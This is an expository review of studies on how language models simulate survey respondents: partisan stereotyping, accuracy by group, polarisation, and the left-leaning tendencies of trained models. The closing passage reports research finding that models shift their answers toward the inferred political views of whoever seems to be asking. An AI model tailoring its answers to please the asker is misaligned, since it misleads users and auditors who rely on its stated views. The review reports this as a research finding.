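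A test on Singapore counts against this view. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated samples with real answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes. With one simulation method, the samples kept an average of only 24% of the real spread of answers, measured by standard deviation. On homosexuality, which the paper describes as Singapore's one live moral dispute, they kept 70%. So models may reproduce disagreement better when a topic is known to be contested. But these figures cover the whole population, so they don't rule out stereotyping within groups. A model could preserve much of the overall spread by giving old and young people opposing views while making each generation unanimous.

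### Minority groups and dissenters

Stereotyping does the most harm to people whose views are unusual for their group. Shor and colleagues cite research by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, who found that models "flatten" identity groups by misrepresenting the range of views within them. A model can flatten a group without caricaturing it. For example, if it portrayed every Republican as mildly favourable to vaccines, it would leave out both the sceptics and the enthusiasts.

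*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) tested more directly how models represent dissenters. It calls a persona incongruous if real survey respondents in the persona's group are less likely than others to hold its view, as with a liberal who supports more military spending. The models were 9.7% less steerable towards incongruous personas than towards congruous ones, even though each persona's description stated the view.

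Incongruous views can be common. Being a Republican makes someone less likely to support school vaccine requirements, so a Republican who supports them is incongruous by this definition, even though most Republicans do. A model that has trouble representing such people would misrepresent more than half of the party.

Models also exaggerate differences between demographic groups. *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (2024) compared GPT-4o's simulation of the 2020 American presidential election with Pew data. Real male voters preferred the Republican candidate by 2 points, while simulated male voters preferred him by 47.6. Perhaps a model relies on whichever label in the prompt has the strongest political associations, which is often party when the prompt includes it.

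Shor and colleagues claim that models do substantially worse for less common groups, such as Black Republicans, but their figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo only partly support this. The errors below are the average difference, across the 30 questions, between a group's real and simulated support for a policy, so 0.295 means 29.5 percentage points. The draft doesn't define its "majority" column, which probably gives the share of questions on which the model correctly predicted the side taken by the group's majority.

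| Group | Respondents | Average error | "Majority" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Republicans | 4,804 | 0.295 | 0.80 |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 0.290 | 0.83 |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 0.269 | 0.50 |
| All Democrats | 7,701 | 0.176 | 0.90 |
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 0.165 | 0.90 |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 0.208 | 0.90 |

GPT-3.5's average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans than for Republicans as a whole. But the model did much worse for Black Republicans on the "majority" measure, and if that column means what it seems to, it was no better than chance at identifying which side most of them were on. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, so its estimates of their support for a policy have a margin of error of about nine points, and the majority view is uncertain on closely divided questions. The results for Black Democrats are more reliable, and the model was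 less accurate for them than for White Democrats.

Small differences in this table deserve little weight. When Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same facts about 200 respondents in 100 different orders, its estimate of support for a policy varied by 6 to 20 points, depending on the question. The difference between the parties is harder to dismiss because it appears in many other models.

### Why Republicans would fare worse than Democrats

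Models' overreliance on party explains why simulated Democrats and Republicans are too far apart, but it doesn't obviously explain why models simulate one party more accurately than the other. Exaggeration should reduce accuracy for both. In Jeoung and colleagues' formula, if $\gamma$ is the same for both parties, a model places Republicans too far right and Democrats too far left by the same amount.

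Shor and colleagues nevertheless found a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats in all 31 models in their table of errors by party (two of the entries look like the same Claude model). On the median question, GPT-4.1 nano was off by 8.4 points for Democrats and 24.2 for Republicans. GPT-5 mini had the smallest error for Republicans, at 19.0 points, compared with 10.9 for Democrats.

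Some of this error clearly comes from exaggerating the two parties' views in opposite directions. GPT-3.5's average error was 17.6 points for Democrats, 16.7 for independents and 29.5 for Republicans, but only 10.3 for all respondents together. If the errors had always gone in the same direction, the overall error would have been about 21 points, so roughly half of it cancelled out when the groups were combined. This helps to explain how a simulated poll can look fairly accurate overall while misrepresenting both parties.

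A model that stereotyped both parties equally could still be less accurate for Republicans on topics where they are more divided than Democrats, such as vaccines. But this can't fully explain GPT-3.5's errors on Shor and colleagues' 30 questions. A model that always gave a party's majority answer would be at most 50 points out. On its worst questions, GPT-3.5 was 57 points out for Republicans and 54 for Democrats, which is only possible if it put the party's majority on the wrong side.

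Shor and colleagues' other measure of accuracy mostly reverses the result. They combined each person's 30 answers into an ideal point, a single score for how far left or right the person is, and compared the real scores with the simulated ones. On this measure, 18 of 27 models were less accurate for Democrats. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, had a median error of 12 points for Democrats and 33 for Republicans on individual questions, but its squared error on ideal points was three times as large for Democrats. This may be because a model can make Democrats slightly too liberal on almost every question, and these small errors add up. The bigger errors for Republicans might partly cancel out if some made them too conservative and others too liberal.

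Jeoung and colleagues also didn't find that models stereotype Republicans more than Democrats. They estimated how strongly distinctive answers pulled each model's placement of a party away from the real average of that party's supporters. On the election survey questions, the pull was stronger for Democrats in all six models. But the estimates are very noisy (GPT-4's was 3.37 for Democrats, with a standard deviation of 6.60), so they are weak evidence that models stereotype Democrats more.

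Models might represent Republicans less accurately than Democrats if stereotypes of Republicans are less accurate, and there is some evidence that people's stereotypes are. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), about 250 supporters of each party rated their own environmental attitudes on a scale from 1 to 5 and estimated the other side's. Republicans averaged 3.73, but Democrats put them at 2.16. Democrats averaged 4.15, and Republicans put them at 3.96. Democrats' error was about eight times as large. If models learn about Republicans largely from text by people who misjudge them this badly, they could reproduce this difference. The study covers a single topic, though, and didn't trace any model's errors to its training text.

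Besides polarisation, this explanation also requires an imbalance in what models learn about the two parties. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the more detail they let models invent about simulated voters, the further left the voters drifted, until every state voted Democratic. Stereotyping alone should have made the Republican states more Republican.

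## The view that polarisation makes opinions easier to predict

Some researchers expect language models to do best on polarised topics, because party is a good guide to people's opinions on them. If most Democrats hold one view and most Republicans the opposite one, a model that gives everyone their party's usual answer will be right about most people.

In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026), writing for the American polling company Verasight, make this case most directly. They argue that for a simulated sample to be good, the model must have information about what different groups think, and the groups must differ in predictable ways. Partisan topics tend to meet both conditions, because people write about them constantly and opinion on them follows party. Morris and Leff contrast voting with a taste for pumpkin spice lattes, which a person's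 demographics do little to predict.

### How much a party label adds

Vaccine polls show when this argument works. For *Americans’ Largely Positive Views of Childhood Vaccines Hold Steady* (Funk, Tyson and colleagues, 2023), Pew asked 10,701 adults in March 2023 whether the benefits of the MMR and COVID-19 vaccines each outweigh the risks. The table shows how often two simple guessing rules would be right, assuming equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and counting the few non-answers as "no". The last column is the proportionate reduction in error from knowing a person's party.

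| Statement | Democrats who agree | Republicans who agree | Right if guessing "yes" for all | Right if guessing each party's majority | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMR vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks | 92% | 86% | 89% | 89% | 0 |
| Schoolchildren should have to get the MMR vaccine | 85% | 57% | 71% | 71% | 0 |
| COVID-19 vaccines' benefits outweigh their risks | 84% | 40% | 62% | 72% | 0.26 |

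Knowing a person's party helps predict their answer only on COVID-19 vaccines, where the majorities of the two parties take opposite sides. On school vaccine requirements, the parties differ by 28 points, but the majority in each gives the same answer, so knowing a person's party doesn't improve the prediction.

"Easier to predict" can mean that knowing someone's party improves a guess more, or that the guess is right more often. Knowing someone's party helps most with COVID-19 vaccines, but guesses about them are still wrong much more often than guesses about the MMR vaccine, on which nearly everyone agrees. People in the same party can also differ widely. Among Republicans aged 65 or over, 54% thought the benefits of COVID-19 vaccines outweighed the risks, compared with 36% of younger Republicans.

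### Algorithmic fidelity

Much of the early optimism about simulated samples came from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022). Argyle and colleagues tested OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 and introduced the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model match those in real groups. At the time, most researchers described a model's bias as a lean in one direction. They argued that GPT-3 instead contained many biases, each resembling those of a particular group, and that giving it a suitable description of a person would bring out the right one.

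They proposed four criteria. First, people should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones. Second, people should be able to infer from an answer what sort of person is supposed to be speaking. Third, the answer should follow naturally from the description in the prompt. Fourth, the links between background, opinions and behaviour in the model's answers should match those in real data.

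The method also has to deal with the fact that people who write online aren't typical of the public. Argyle and colleagues handled this by taking their descriptions from real survey respondents. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{view}) = \sum_{b} P(\text{view} \mid b)\,P(b)$$

where $b$ is a description of a person and $P(b)$ is how common such people are. The survey provides $P(b)$, so the model only has to get $P(\text{view} \mid b)$ right. When party largely determines a view, that probability is close to 0 or 1, and a model that knows which side each party is on can hardly go wrong.

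In their first study, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 write as a series of real survey respondents and list four words to describe each party's supporters. They then hired 2,873 people to judge these lists alongside human ones. The judges thought that 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the human lists came from people. They rated about 40% of each kind as extreme, so GPT-3 doesn't seem to have exaggerated partisan hostility here.

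In the second study, GPT-3 received up to ten facts about each respondent to the American National Election Studies, including party and ideology, and completed a sentence about which presidential candidate the person had voted for. The table shows how often its answer matched the real vote.

| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
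| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Independents who lean to neither party | 59% | 62% | 53% |
| Liberals | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| Conservatives | 84% | 86% | 89% |

GPT-3 was nearly always right about how strong partisans voted, but for independents in 2020 it did little better than chance. It can't have memorised the 2020 results, because its training text ended in 2019. This is good evidence that a model can predict behaviour closely tied to party.

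GPT-3 was also 8 to 11 points more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, but this gap probably has more to do with the voters than with GPT-3. Liberals vote Democratic almost without exception, so their votes are easier to guess. Argyle and colleagues report a correlation that accounts for how lopsided each group's vote is, and on that measure GPT-3 did slightly better for conservatives in all three elections.

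Miranda and Balbi (2025) object in *Simulating Public Opinion* that predicting votes is too easy a test. Ideology predicts votes so well that a high score may reveal little about how well the model simulates people in other respects. Knowing that someone is a strong Republican makes their vote for president easy to guess, but not their view of the measles vaccine.

### A test on 84 policy questions

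Gong and colleagues tested a much wider range of opinions. They took 84 questions on subjects including health care, guns, immigration and abortion from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. They divided respondents into 20 groups by ideology (five categories), gender (two) and race (white or non-white), which gave 1,680 combinations of group and question. GPT-4o mini then estimated how each group had answered each question.

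When the researchers asked for a group's whole distribution of answers, the normalised Wasserstein distance between the estimates and the real answers averaged 0.090. To find out what affected this error, they fitted a regression whose coefficients show how much the error differs between each ideological group and moderates, with the question and the other characteristics held constant. Every group appears equally often, so the coefficients can be converted into rough average errors for each group.

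| Ideology | Coefficient | Implied average error |
|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | −0.002 | 0.082 |
| Liberal | 0.003 | 0.087 |
| Moderate | (baseline) | 0.084 |
| Conservative | 0.015 | 0.099 |
| Very conservative | 0.016 | 0.100 |

The model's error was about a fifth larger for very conservative groups than for very liberal ones. This gap is small compared with the variation between individual estimates, which had a standard deviation of 0.068. Race and gender made almost no difference to the error.

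The gap is wider for average answers alone, where the mean error was 0.147 and the coefficients were 0.065 for very conservative groups and 0.013 for very liberal ones. GPT-4o mini's estimates of how much people disagreed were closest to the truth for very conservative groups. Its main problem was getting their average answer wrong, rather than making them too alike. Gong and colleagues don't report the direction of the error, so the model may have exaggerated conservatives' views or pulled them towards the centre.

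Asking for the whole distribution of a group's answers affected the model's error far more than which group it was estimating. When GPT-4o mini instead answered twenty times as a member of the group, its average error rose by 0.107 to roughly 0.2. It often gave the same answer every time. Asking for a distribution produced a smaller error in 77% of the 1,680 cases, and most of the exceptions that Gong and colleagues describe involved groups whose members nearly all agreed.

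### Whether partisan topics had smaller errors

Gong and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini predicted opinion on abortion better than opinion on the average topic. This would support the idea that polarisation makes opinions easier to predict, since abortion is one of the most partisan issues in American politics. But the evidence is indirect, because they didn't report the average error on abortion questions. Instead, they used a program to turn the wording of each question into 100 numbers, which they put into the regression. One of these numbers tended to be higher for abortion questions (a correlation of 0.43), and GPT-4o mini's error tended to be smaller where that number was higher.

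The same reasoning suggests that opinions about the government are harder to predict, even though approval of politicians is usually very partisan too. Another of the numbers was higher for questions about whether people approve of the government (a correlation of 0.33), and errors were larger where that number was higher. Neither correlation is strong, and together they don't establish that partisan topics are easier to predict.

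There is stronger evidence that the size of the error for each group depends on the question. The regression explained 31% of the variation in errors on questions not used to fit it. This rose to 53% when Gong and colleagues let the effects of ideology, race and gender vary with the wording of the question. The gap in error between liberals and conservatives is probably wider on some topics than on others, though the published coefficients don't show which.

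The results come from a single small model. Its training text runs to October 2023, several months after the survey's release, so it might include summaries of the answers.

### Verasight's tests

Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, has compared simulated samples with its own polls in a series of reports. The company benefits commercially if simulated samples perform badly, which is a reason for some caution about its harsher conclusions but makes its favourable results on polarised topics more believable.

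*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) compared a poll of 1,500 adults with the answers several OpenAI models gave when told to respond as each of those adults. The best model, GPT-4o mini, was off by an average of 4 points per answer option on Donald Trump's job approval. It estimated that 39% approved and 60% disapproved, while in the poll 42% approved and 55% disapproved.

The model's predictions were less accurate below the national level. The average error for racial and age groups was 8 points, and the model put disapproval among Black respondents at 85% when the actual figure was 70%. It assigned the opposite view to about a fifth of the people who disapproved of Trump and about a fifth of those who approved of him. Many of these mistakes cancelled out in the national figures.

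Morris also asked about a proposal to limit cities' zoning rules so that developers could build more homes. This was a fairly new debate with no clear party lines. Among real respondents, 28% supported the proposal, 43% preferred to keep the rules and 29% didn't know. GPT-4o mini's answers were 59% in support, 41% against and none unsure, so it got the most common answer wrong.

A newer model and more information didn't reliably help. Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, gave GPT-5 each person's voting record and opinion of Trump's tariffs. The best version came within a point on which party people planned to vote for in the congressional elections, but the error was still 11.3 points on whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or offer them legal status. Immigration divides the parties sharply, so polarisation alone doesn't guarantee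 a good estimate.

Morris and Leff ran the widest test, using GPT-5.2 and 52 single-answer questions submitted by other researchers. Errors averaged 12.1 points per answer option on politics and 23.4 on health care. Some of the most accurate estimates were for partisan subjects, such as restricting Black Lives Matter protests (2.5 points) and responsibility for the war in Ukraine (5.3 points). The prompts included how each person had voted in 2024, which would have helped the model estimate answers on these subjects.

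The overall error of 14.5 points is very large. The questions averaged nearly six answer options, so only about 17% of respondents chose a typical option.

The high error on health care doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 misjudged attitudes to vaccines, because several of the questions asked about personal experience, such as whether people had received inadequate care. On one of these questions, 43% of respondents said it had always been easy to get the care they needed, an answer that GPT-5.2 never chose. These figures come from the question-by-question tables in Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, an online companion to the report.

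The tables also show that a model can produce a large party gap where party is irrelevant. Asked how often they deliberately unplug from their devices, 31% of real Democrats and 24% of real Republicans said "rarely". In GPT-5.2's simulated sample, the figures were 7% and 47%, so a 7-point gap became a 40-point gap in the opposite direction. If models use party whether or not it is relevant, they should do comparatively well on topics where party matters.

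Morris and Leff's evidence that polarisation makes opinions easier to predict is suggestive but incomplete. They picked the partisan questions after seeing which ones had the smallest errors, and did not measure how polarised each of the 52 questions was. They also compared results for the whole population, where errors in predicting the two parties' views can cancel out.

### Predictable opinions that models still miss

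A language model can predict an opinion poorly even when that opinion is predictable. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, using a 2024 election survey in Taiwan. They gave three language models each respondent's demographics and answers to 28 questions, and had them predict the answers to 14 others. For comparison, they trained a random forest, a standard statistical method, on other people's answers to the same survey.

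The models did best on the question of which party would most improve welfare, with 67% of their answers exactly right. They got 63% right on how well the government had handled COVID-19, but only 44% on the economic outlook. Ku and colleagues explain the differences with a long-standing idea from political science, that opinions closely tied to party are more "constrained" by a person's other opinions and so easier to infer.

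Taiwan's central political division doesn't fit the pattern. The models averaged 23% accuracy, their worst result, on whether the island should move towards independence or unification with China. The question used an eleven-point scale, which makes exact matches harder, but the random forest reached 56%. The respondents' other answers evidently contained a lot of information that the language models did not use. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models hedge on such a sensitive subject.

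Miranda and Balbi found something similar with American opinion on gun regulation, another polarised topic. Google's Gemma 3 12B matched individuals' answers less well than a random forest, regardless of which set of facts about the respondents the two models received. Polarisation makes more information available to a model, but the model may not use it properly.

### What an accuracy of 0.94 on childhood vaccines is worth

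*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (Li and Yao, 2025) reports the most impressive result on vaccines. GPT-4.1 predicted beliefs about childhood vaccines with up to 94% accuracy. It predicted votes with only 61% accuracy, slightly worse than the 65% of an ordinary regression.

Most Americans agree about childhood vaccines, while American elections are close, so these figures may exaggerate how much easier it is to predict vaccine opinions than votes. Li and Yao used the same March 2023 Pew survey as Funk and colleagues, in which 88% of adults said the MMR vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks, 10% said the reverse and about 1% didn't answer. If this was the question behind the 0.94, a program that guessed "benefits" for everyone would score 0.88.

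The lazy guess would therefore earn about 94% of the model's score (0.88/0.94). GPT-4.1's own contribution would be the other 0.06, which corresponds to a proportionate reduction in error of

$$\text{PRE} = \frac{0.12 - 0.06}{0.12} = 0.5$$

Leaving out the people who gave no answer raises the accuracy of the lazy guess to about 0.90 and lowers the reduction in error to about 0.4. A reduction of that size would still be respectable, and better than the scores of about 0.3 for Shor and colleagues' GPT models on policy questions.

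The improvement may not be so large. "Up to" 0.94 means that this was the best of several results. The abstract doesn't give the question or the number of people tested, and a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about six points, as large as the model's advantage. The result also depends on who is tested. Among upper-income adults in the Pew survey, 95% said the benefits outweigh the risks, so guessing that answer for everyone in that group would score higher than 0.94.

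On the other hand, the result would be remarkable if it referred to school requirements, which 70% of adults supported. Always guessing the majority answer would then score only 0.70, and the model would have removed 80% of the errors. That seems unlikely, since knowing someone's party doesn't improve the guess on that question, but it shows that an accuracy figure means little without the majority share.

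Miranda and Balbi made this comparison for ten political topics. Gemma usually did better than a program that always gave the most common answer, although the program had slightly higher individual accuracy on drug addiction.

### How both views can hold

High average accuracy can hide a gap between the parties. In the 2023 data, always guessing that people favour the MMR vaccine would be right 6 points more often for Democrats than for Republicans. By late 2025, the overall share in favour had slipped to 84% because fewer Republicans agreed (The 19th, 2025, reporting Pew's newer survey). The same guess would now be slightly less accurate overall, and the gap would have grown to 14 points.

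Abortion may be a similar case. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, simulated American opinion on abortion well mainly because it was accurate about Democrats and liberals. GPT-4o tended to portray those groups as less liberal than they are. The pattern among the models reversed for Republicans and conservatives, so which party is represented less well can depend on the model.

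Some of these gaps exist only because one party is more divided, as with the MMR guess. Division alone doesn't explain the gap that Gong and colleagues found, because they compared whole distributions of answers. A model that gave the correct percentages would have had no error for any group, however divided the group was. GPT-4o mini represented conservatives less accurately, even if it handled some partisan topics well.

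Polarisation can also make individual answers harder to predict before it makes them easier. Suppose nearly everyone in both parties supports a vaccine, and Republicans then gradually turn against it. Guessing a Republican's view from their party becomes less accurate as more Republicans depart from the majority view, until they are evenly split, and then more accurate as most come to oppose the vaccine. Republican opinion on COVID-19 vaccines has already passed that midpoint. Republicans are almost evenly split on school vaccine requirements, which 52% of them supported in Pew's 2025 poll.

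## The view that training gives models a general political lean

Stereotyping and predictability both depend on how divided people are about a topic. A third explanation is that the way developers train models makes them reproduce liberal opinions more readily than conservative ones on most subjects, including taxes, health care and vaccination.

The argument is that models lean liberal when they answer in their own voice, and that this lean carries over when they answer as a conservative. Many studies support the first claim, but few have tested the second.

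### Santurkar and colleagues' comparison with 60 groups

Much of this research builds on Santurkar and colleagues' 2023 study. They took questions from 15 Pew polls on subjects such as privacy, guns and health. For each question, they compared the spread of a model's answers with the spread among the American public and among 60 groups within it, such as Democrats, Mormons and people aged 65 or over. They scored how closely the two spreads matched, with 1 meaning an exact match.

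None of the nine models matched the public well. Most agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change, and each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. The table shows the scores of two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the post-trained text-davinci-003.

| Respondents | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Difference |
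|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The base model matched liberals and conservatives about equally well. The post-trained model matched everyone less well, but the drop was about twice as large for very conservative people as for liberals. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the effect of post-training.

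Text-davinci-003 matched even liberals poorly because it was far too certain. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. On contentious topics, its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement within those groups.

Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the lean may come from the people who rated replies during post-training. OpenAI's models were closest to liberal, well-educated and high-income Americans. The raters OpenAI had described for an earlier model were mostly young, many had degrees, and almost none were over 65. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) describes raters' backgrounds as the dominant explanation for the lean, but Santurkar and colleagues caution that OpenAI may have used different raters for the models they tested. Post-training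 doesn't always have this effect, since a post-trained model from another company, AI21 Labs, stayed close to the base models.

Steering helped only modestly. Santurkar and colleagues steered the models towards 22 groups on 500 of the most contentious questions. For each question they counted only the prompt that worked best out of three, which makes the results look better than a single prompt would. Most models came closer to the group they were meant to represent. But the improvement was usually about the same for every group, so the groups a model had matched worst at the start were still behind afterwards. This could mean that the lean persists in role-played answers, or that some groups are harder to predict.

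### The lean in newer models

Later models also lean left. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 43 models 46 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study and placed the answers on the same scale as those of 60,000 voters. Strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Every model fell on the Democratic side, and some, including GPT-4o, were considerably more liberal than the average strong Democrat.

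The prompt told each model to pretend to be an American voter, without saying what kind, so the answers aren't quite the models' own. Removing that instruction changed the answers only moderately. Agreement between the two sets was about 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The lean varied by issue. Most models were to the left of strong Democrats on health care, government spending, climate and welfare, but between the two parties on guns, immigration and taxes. They also looked much more moderate when Aldahoul and colleagues asked them to vote on bills in Congress. A bill's description often doesn't make clear which side is liberal, so models may lean only when a question is recognisably political.

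In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) provide evidence that the lean is stronger on more polarised questions. They put 1,540 Pew questions to six models, including GPT-5, and measured whether each answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers. The models were closer to Democrats on 57–63% of all the questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 that divided the parties most. These figures imply a range of 51–60% for the other questions, not far above what a model with no lean would score.

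There is also a mathematical reason to expect this pattern. If $M$ is a model's set of own-voice answers, $D$ the Democrats' and $R$ the Republicans', then the Wasserstein distances between them must satisfy

$$|W(M,R) - W(M,D)| \le W(D,R)$$

A model's answer can't be much closer to one party's views than to the other's if the parties nearly agree. Pew's 2025 poll found a partisan gap of 14 points on whether the MMR vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks. On a yes-or-no version of that question, a model answering in its own voice could be at most 14 points closer to Democrats than to Republicans, however far left it leaned. On KFF's question about whether COVID-19 vaccines are safe for children, the limit would be 51 points. Role-played answers have no such limit, because the model answers separately for each party and could get one right and the other badly wrong.

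### The political content of training text

The lean could come from the models' training text. Most companies keep that text secret. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues therefore studied three model families whose developers have published theirs. They took large random samples of English documents and had two other language models label each as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

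| Training text | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

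Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The post-training data had less political content, but that content was more one-sided. The true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be even higher, because when the method was tested on news articles that people had labelled, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

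Ceron and colleagues then compared the positions in the text with the positions the models took. For each of eight policy areas, such as welfare, migration and environmental protection, they scored the text as

$$\text{stance} = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

where $S$ is the number of documents supporting a policy and $O$ the number opposing it. They scored the models on 239 statements from European voting guides. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88, and the correlation was already above 0.9 in the OLMo 3 base model.

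This is suggestive, but each correlation is based on only eight data points, and Ceron and colleagues stress that the correlations don't show cause. Vaccination wasn't one of the eight areas. The counts also don't show that models lack conservative text to learn from. Dolma 3 is about four terabytes, so even 2% of its documents would contain a huge amount of conservative writing. A model could take its default opinions from the majority of political documents and still learn the minority's views well.

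A more direct test is how well a model predicts each party's language. The standard measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text easier to predict:

$$\text{PPL}(t) = 2^{-\frac{1}{L}\log_2 P(t)}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the probability the model gives to the whole text $t$, and $L$ is the number of fragments in $t$. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next fragment as if there were 20 equally likely options.

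In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measured how well ten models predicted text from different political parties, using manifestos and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages. For ten of the languages, they ranked five families of parties, giving 4 points to the family a model predicted best and 0 to the one it predicted worst. With the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, social democrats averaged 3.3 points, conservatives 2.4, the radical left 2.1, liberals 1.8, and nationalists and the radical right 0.4.

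These results don't fit a simple left-right lean, since the model predicted conservatives better than the radical left. In speeches to the European Parliament, the same model's perplexity was 17.7 for the main centre-left group and 17.8 for the main centre-right one, but 21.0 for the Greens. Models seem to do best with large, established parties and worst with nationalists. Whether this makes simulated Republicans less accurate depends partly on which of these party families today's Republican Party most resembles. Perplexity reflects style and vocabulary as well as opinion, and politicians in parliament may speak quite differently from voters talking about vaccines.

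### What post-training changes

Lerner and Yvon found that post-training barely changed which parties a model predicted well. Perplexities before and after it had a correlation of at least 0.97. But post-training can greatly change a model's answers to survey questions. Aldahoul and colleagues tested three model families before and after post-training, and all three moved left. On the 2022 questions, Qwen 2.5 7B moved 3.4 points, Falcon 3 moved 2.9 and Llama 3.1 70B moved 1.0, and all of them ended up close to the average strong Democrat.

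Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training creates most of the lean, or at least greatly amplifies it. This is hard to reconcile with Ceron and colleagues' finding that a base model already takes the same sides as its training text. Base models' unreliable answers to questionnaires may partly explain the conflict. Mistral Nemo, which Aldahoul and colleagues had to exclude, chose "support" for every policy when that option came first and "oppose" when the order was reversed. A model that answers erratically will score near the centre of a political scale whatever its training text contained. The three remaining base models were much less sensitive to the order, but they still gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), which combined four methods, placed base models mildly left of centre. A weak lean from pre-training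 that post-training strengthens would fit most of these results.

Post-training can also make a model sound neutral without removing what it has learned about the parties. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) examined the internal numbers that Llama 3.1 8B computes as it processes text. Tam had previously used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a weighted combination of these numbers that works as a partisan score. A randomly chosen tweet by a Republican scores higher than a randomly chosen tweet by a Democrat about 93% of the time.

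Tam then gave the model 84 unfinished sentences, before and after post-training. The base model tended to take a side, though not always the same one. It completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and wrote that Medicare for All would be a disaster. The post-trained model gave a balanced overview every time, and its partisan scores varied less than a third as much. Tam also altered each version's internal numbers to push it towards themes such as attacks on Biden or progressive advocacy. This made the base model's text more partisan. The post-trained model's partisan score moved by the same amount, but its text stayed balanced.

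In Tam's earlier work, however, pushing the post-trained model along the whole partisan direction did make it write partisan text. The information about the parties was evidently still in the model, and post-training had mostly stopped the model from using it by default. Tam studied one small model and picked out the partisan themes by hand. The partisan score also came from the post-trained version, which makes it a less reliable guide to the base model. But the result suggests that a model whose default answers are neutral, or even liberal, may still contain information about how Republicans talk. Tam didn't test whether the model uses that information when told to answer as a Republican.

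### Topics, languages and the limits of questionnaires

Some models' political lean varies by topic and language, whereas a general lean should appear across both. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which were liberal overall, were closer to conservatives on religion. Walker and Timoneda (2025), in *Is ChatGPT conservative or liberal?*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write about abortion in several languages. Both models were more conservative in Polish than in Swedish, which matches opinion in the two countries and suggests that the training text matters.

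GPT-4 was more liberal on abortion than GPT-3.5 in Polish, Swedish and English. But when Walker and Timoneda asked the models to classify American politicians' tweets about economics and health as liberal or conservative, GPT-4 was less liberal than GPT-3.5 in Swedish and more conservative in Polish. They attribute these changes to the filters that OpenAI added to GPT-4. However, OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on newer text, so the filters may not be the only cause.

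Questionnaires can create or exaggerate a lean. Tam points out that a model which must agree or disagree can't say that there are good arguments on both sides, and its forced choices may happen to be scored as liberal. Small changes of wording can also reverse an answer. But the most popular questionnaire, the Political Compass Test, probably understates the lean. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 statements on it that express right-wing views and 20 that express left-wing ones, so a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will look more right-wing than it is.

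Their main objection is that a model's answers depend on who seems to be asking. They added one sentence before each of the 500 most partisan Pew questions: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the person asking claimed to be a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose from the same baseline to only 85–93%. With no introduction, the models usually guessed that a researcher or pollster was asking. On the 30 most partisan questions, they answered 75% of the time that this person wanted the answer Democrats prefer.

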